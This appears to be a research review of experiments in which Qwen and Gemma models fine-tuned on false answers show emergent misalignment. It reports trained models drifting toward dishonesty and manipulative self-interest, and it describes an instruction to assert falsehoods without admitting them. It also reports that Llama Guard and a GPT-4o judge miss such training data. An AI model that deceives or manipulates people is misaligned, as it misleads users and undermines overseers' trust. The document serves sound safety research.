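To check whether the model believed the new fact, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the words those activations make more likely. When the original model answered with a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often in the lens's output. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This supports the behavioural results, although a model could represent that a fact is false in a way these words don't capture.

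The model evidently keeps the old fact under this method, because its belief in the false fact stayed at its original level when the prompt didn't mention it. The prompt-based model also remained better at telling real things from invented ones than the models trained on single facts. Those models showed the same drift that Nutter and colleagues found before grafting. Sutradhar and Roger recommend their method for research, not for models in public use.

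### Training on answers the model represents as false

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied the effects of training that changes what a model says more than what it represents as true. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmful material in one area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on false answers with no harmful content can also cause it.

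They tested for harmful behaviour, or misalignment, using two existing sets of questions unrelated to the training. One came from the 2025 study by Betley and colleagues that first reported emergent misalignment. The other came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who were reproducing later work on the same problem. Each set has its own grading procedure, and the results are the percentage of replies it classified as misaligned, or "concerning" for the AISI set.

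For the mathematics experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had the model write wrong solutions to school-level problems, then make them more wrong in three rounds of rewriting. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each solution was from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the solutions into five groups. The mildest solutions contained a small slip, such as 110 in place of 108, while the worst were close to nonsense. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each group.

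The share of the model's answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. Trivia, cooking and the rules of sports showed the same pattern. In each subject, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI ones. The researchers also reproduced the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

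The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject, but when choosing from a list, their probabilities still favoured the correct answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe this as internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

The wrongness scale measures something besides belief. In the trivia data, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A model trained on thousands of confident absurdities may learn to act like someone who misleads people, whether or not it still represents the true answers. The models' activations shifted towards directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative self-interest, which fits either explanation.

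### Changing one fact at a time

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary update. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, including that Britain voted to leave the European Union and that Germany legalised cannabis. They used 120 questions for each fact, from requests for a short explanation to practical questions, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

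They had the model answer these questions under three kinds of instruction. One described what really happened. Another told the model to answer incorrectly, always relying on the false claim and never admitting that it was false. The third described a coherent world in which the false claim was true and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of questions and answers, so no copy saw the instructions that had produced its training answers.

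To measure what the training left behind, the researchers scored statements of the old and new facts with a truthfulness probe. They call the result the surviving belief in the old fact:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of old fact} - \text{mean score of new fact}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}.$$

Suppose statements that Britain left the EU score 3 on average, statements that it stayed score 1, and scores on unrelated prompts have a standard deviation of 2. The surviving belief is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the model still represents leaving as the truth. If the two averages were 1 and 2, the surviving belief would be (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and the model would represent the false version as the truth.

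All the copies trained on false answers stated the false fact, but some kept more of the old belief than others. Among copies trained on answers produced by an instruction to assert the false fact, those that kept more of the old belief tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. Answers produced from a coherent story led to less misalignment on both sets of questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the twelfth, about mitochondria, they led to less misalignment on the Betley questions and the same amount on the AISI questions.

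Content filters did not detect this difference. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked sets of false answers about seven facts. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any set, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. These filters are designed to detect harmful content, and a false answer such as "Britain is still in the EU" contains none.

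### Did the surviving belief cause the misalignment?

Twelve facts are too few to measure a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the 0.77 on the AISI questions is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.9. The 0.96 is much more precise, but it appears to exclude Pluto, the one clear exception, where the model was more misaligned than expected from its surviving belief.

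How obvious the original fact is could also affect both surviving belief and misalignment. A model is likely to keep believing that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and denying this is an especially blatant falsehood. If training on blatant falsehoods teaches a model to mislead people, misalignment would rise with surviving belief even if the belief had no effect.

The comparison between the instruction and the story partly avoids this problem, because it holds the fact constant. A result as lopsided as 11 out of 12 would occur by chance about once in 300 attempts, so the difference between the two sets of answers is probably real. But the answers differed in more than the belief they produced. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time, though it did little better than chance on a fact it hadn't seen. The answers from the instruction also registered as more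 sycophantic in the original model's activations for all seven facts tested. A model told to answer incorrectly may write slightly differently from one told that it knows the claim to be true, and training could pass on that way of writing.

The results suggest that something besides surviving belief affects misalignment. At the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly in the copies trained on the story's answers. If surviving belief were the whole explanation, its relationship to misalignment should be the same in both sets of copies.

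The probe results also seem to conflict across the two experiments. In the first, more extreme training answers made the probe less able to tell those answers from the truth, while misalignment rose. In the second, misalignment was lowest when the probe rated the new fact at least as highly as the old one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues can explain both results by treating the conflict between different signs of belief as the cause, but this is a looser claim than that surviving belief causes misalignment. It is also unclear how well their probe separates lasting belief from temporary acceptance, since prompting alone changed the readings of Slocum and colleagues' standard probe.

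A more direct test would change the surviving belief while keeping the fact and the training answers the same. Using F-Learning, researchers could subtract a task vector for the old fact from one copy of the model and a vector for an unrelated fact from another, then train both on the same false answers. The explanation that surviving belief causes misalignment would become much stronger if the first copy ended up with less of both than the second, and doubtful if only the surviving belief fell.

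Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and only on Qwen and Gemma models. They did not try full fine-tuning or training on synthetic documents. Training on synthetic documents may well cause less misalignment of this kind, since it often produces deeper belief, but the question-and-answer results cannot show that.

### Updates about real events

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a false one. This is plausible for a bare statement such as "The prime minister is Andy Burnham", but less so for one that includes a date, because a model from 2025 has no specific reason to reject it.

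The experiment doesn't cover events that are new to the model. The only facts the researchers dropped were events after the model's training cutoff, because the model had no belief in the true outcome for training to overturn. Routine updates mostly concern such events, so they may cause less misalignment than these results suggest, or none. Among the facts the researchers kept, the choice between instruction and story mattered most for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. It made almost no difference for three facts closer to news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

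To check an update, a developer could ask the model unrelated questions and compare its answers with those of a copy trained in the same way on the old facts. The comparison would show how much of any change came from fine-tuning itself. When a fact has changed in the real world, such as who holds an office, testing whether the model still believes the old fact requires a probe that uses statements about who holds the office now, because the old answer is still true of the past.
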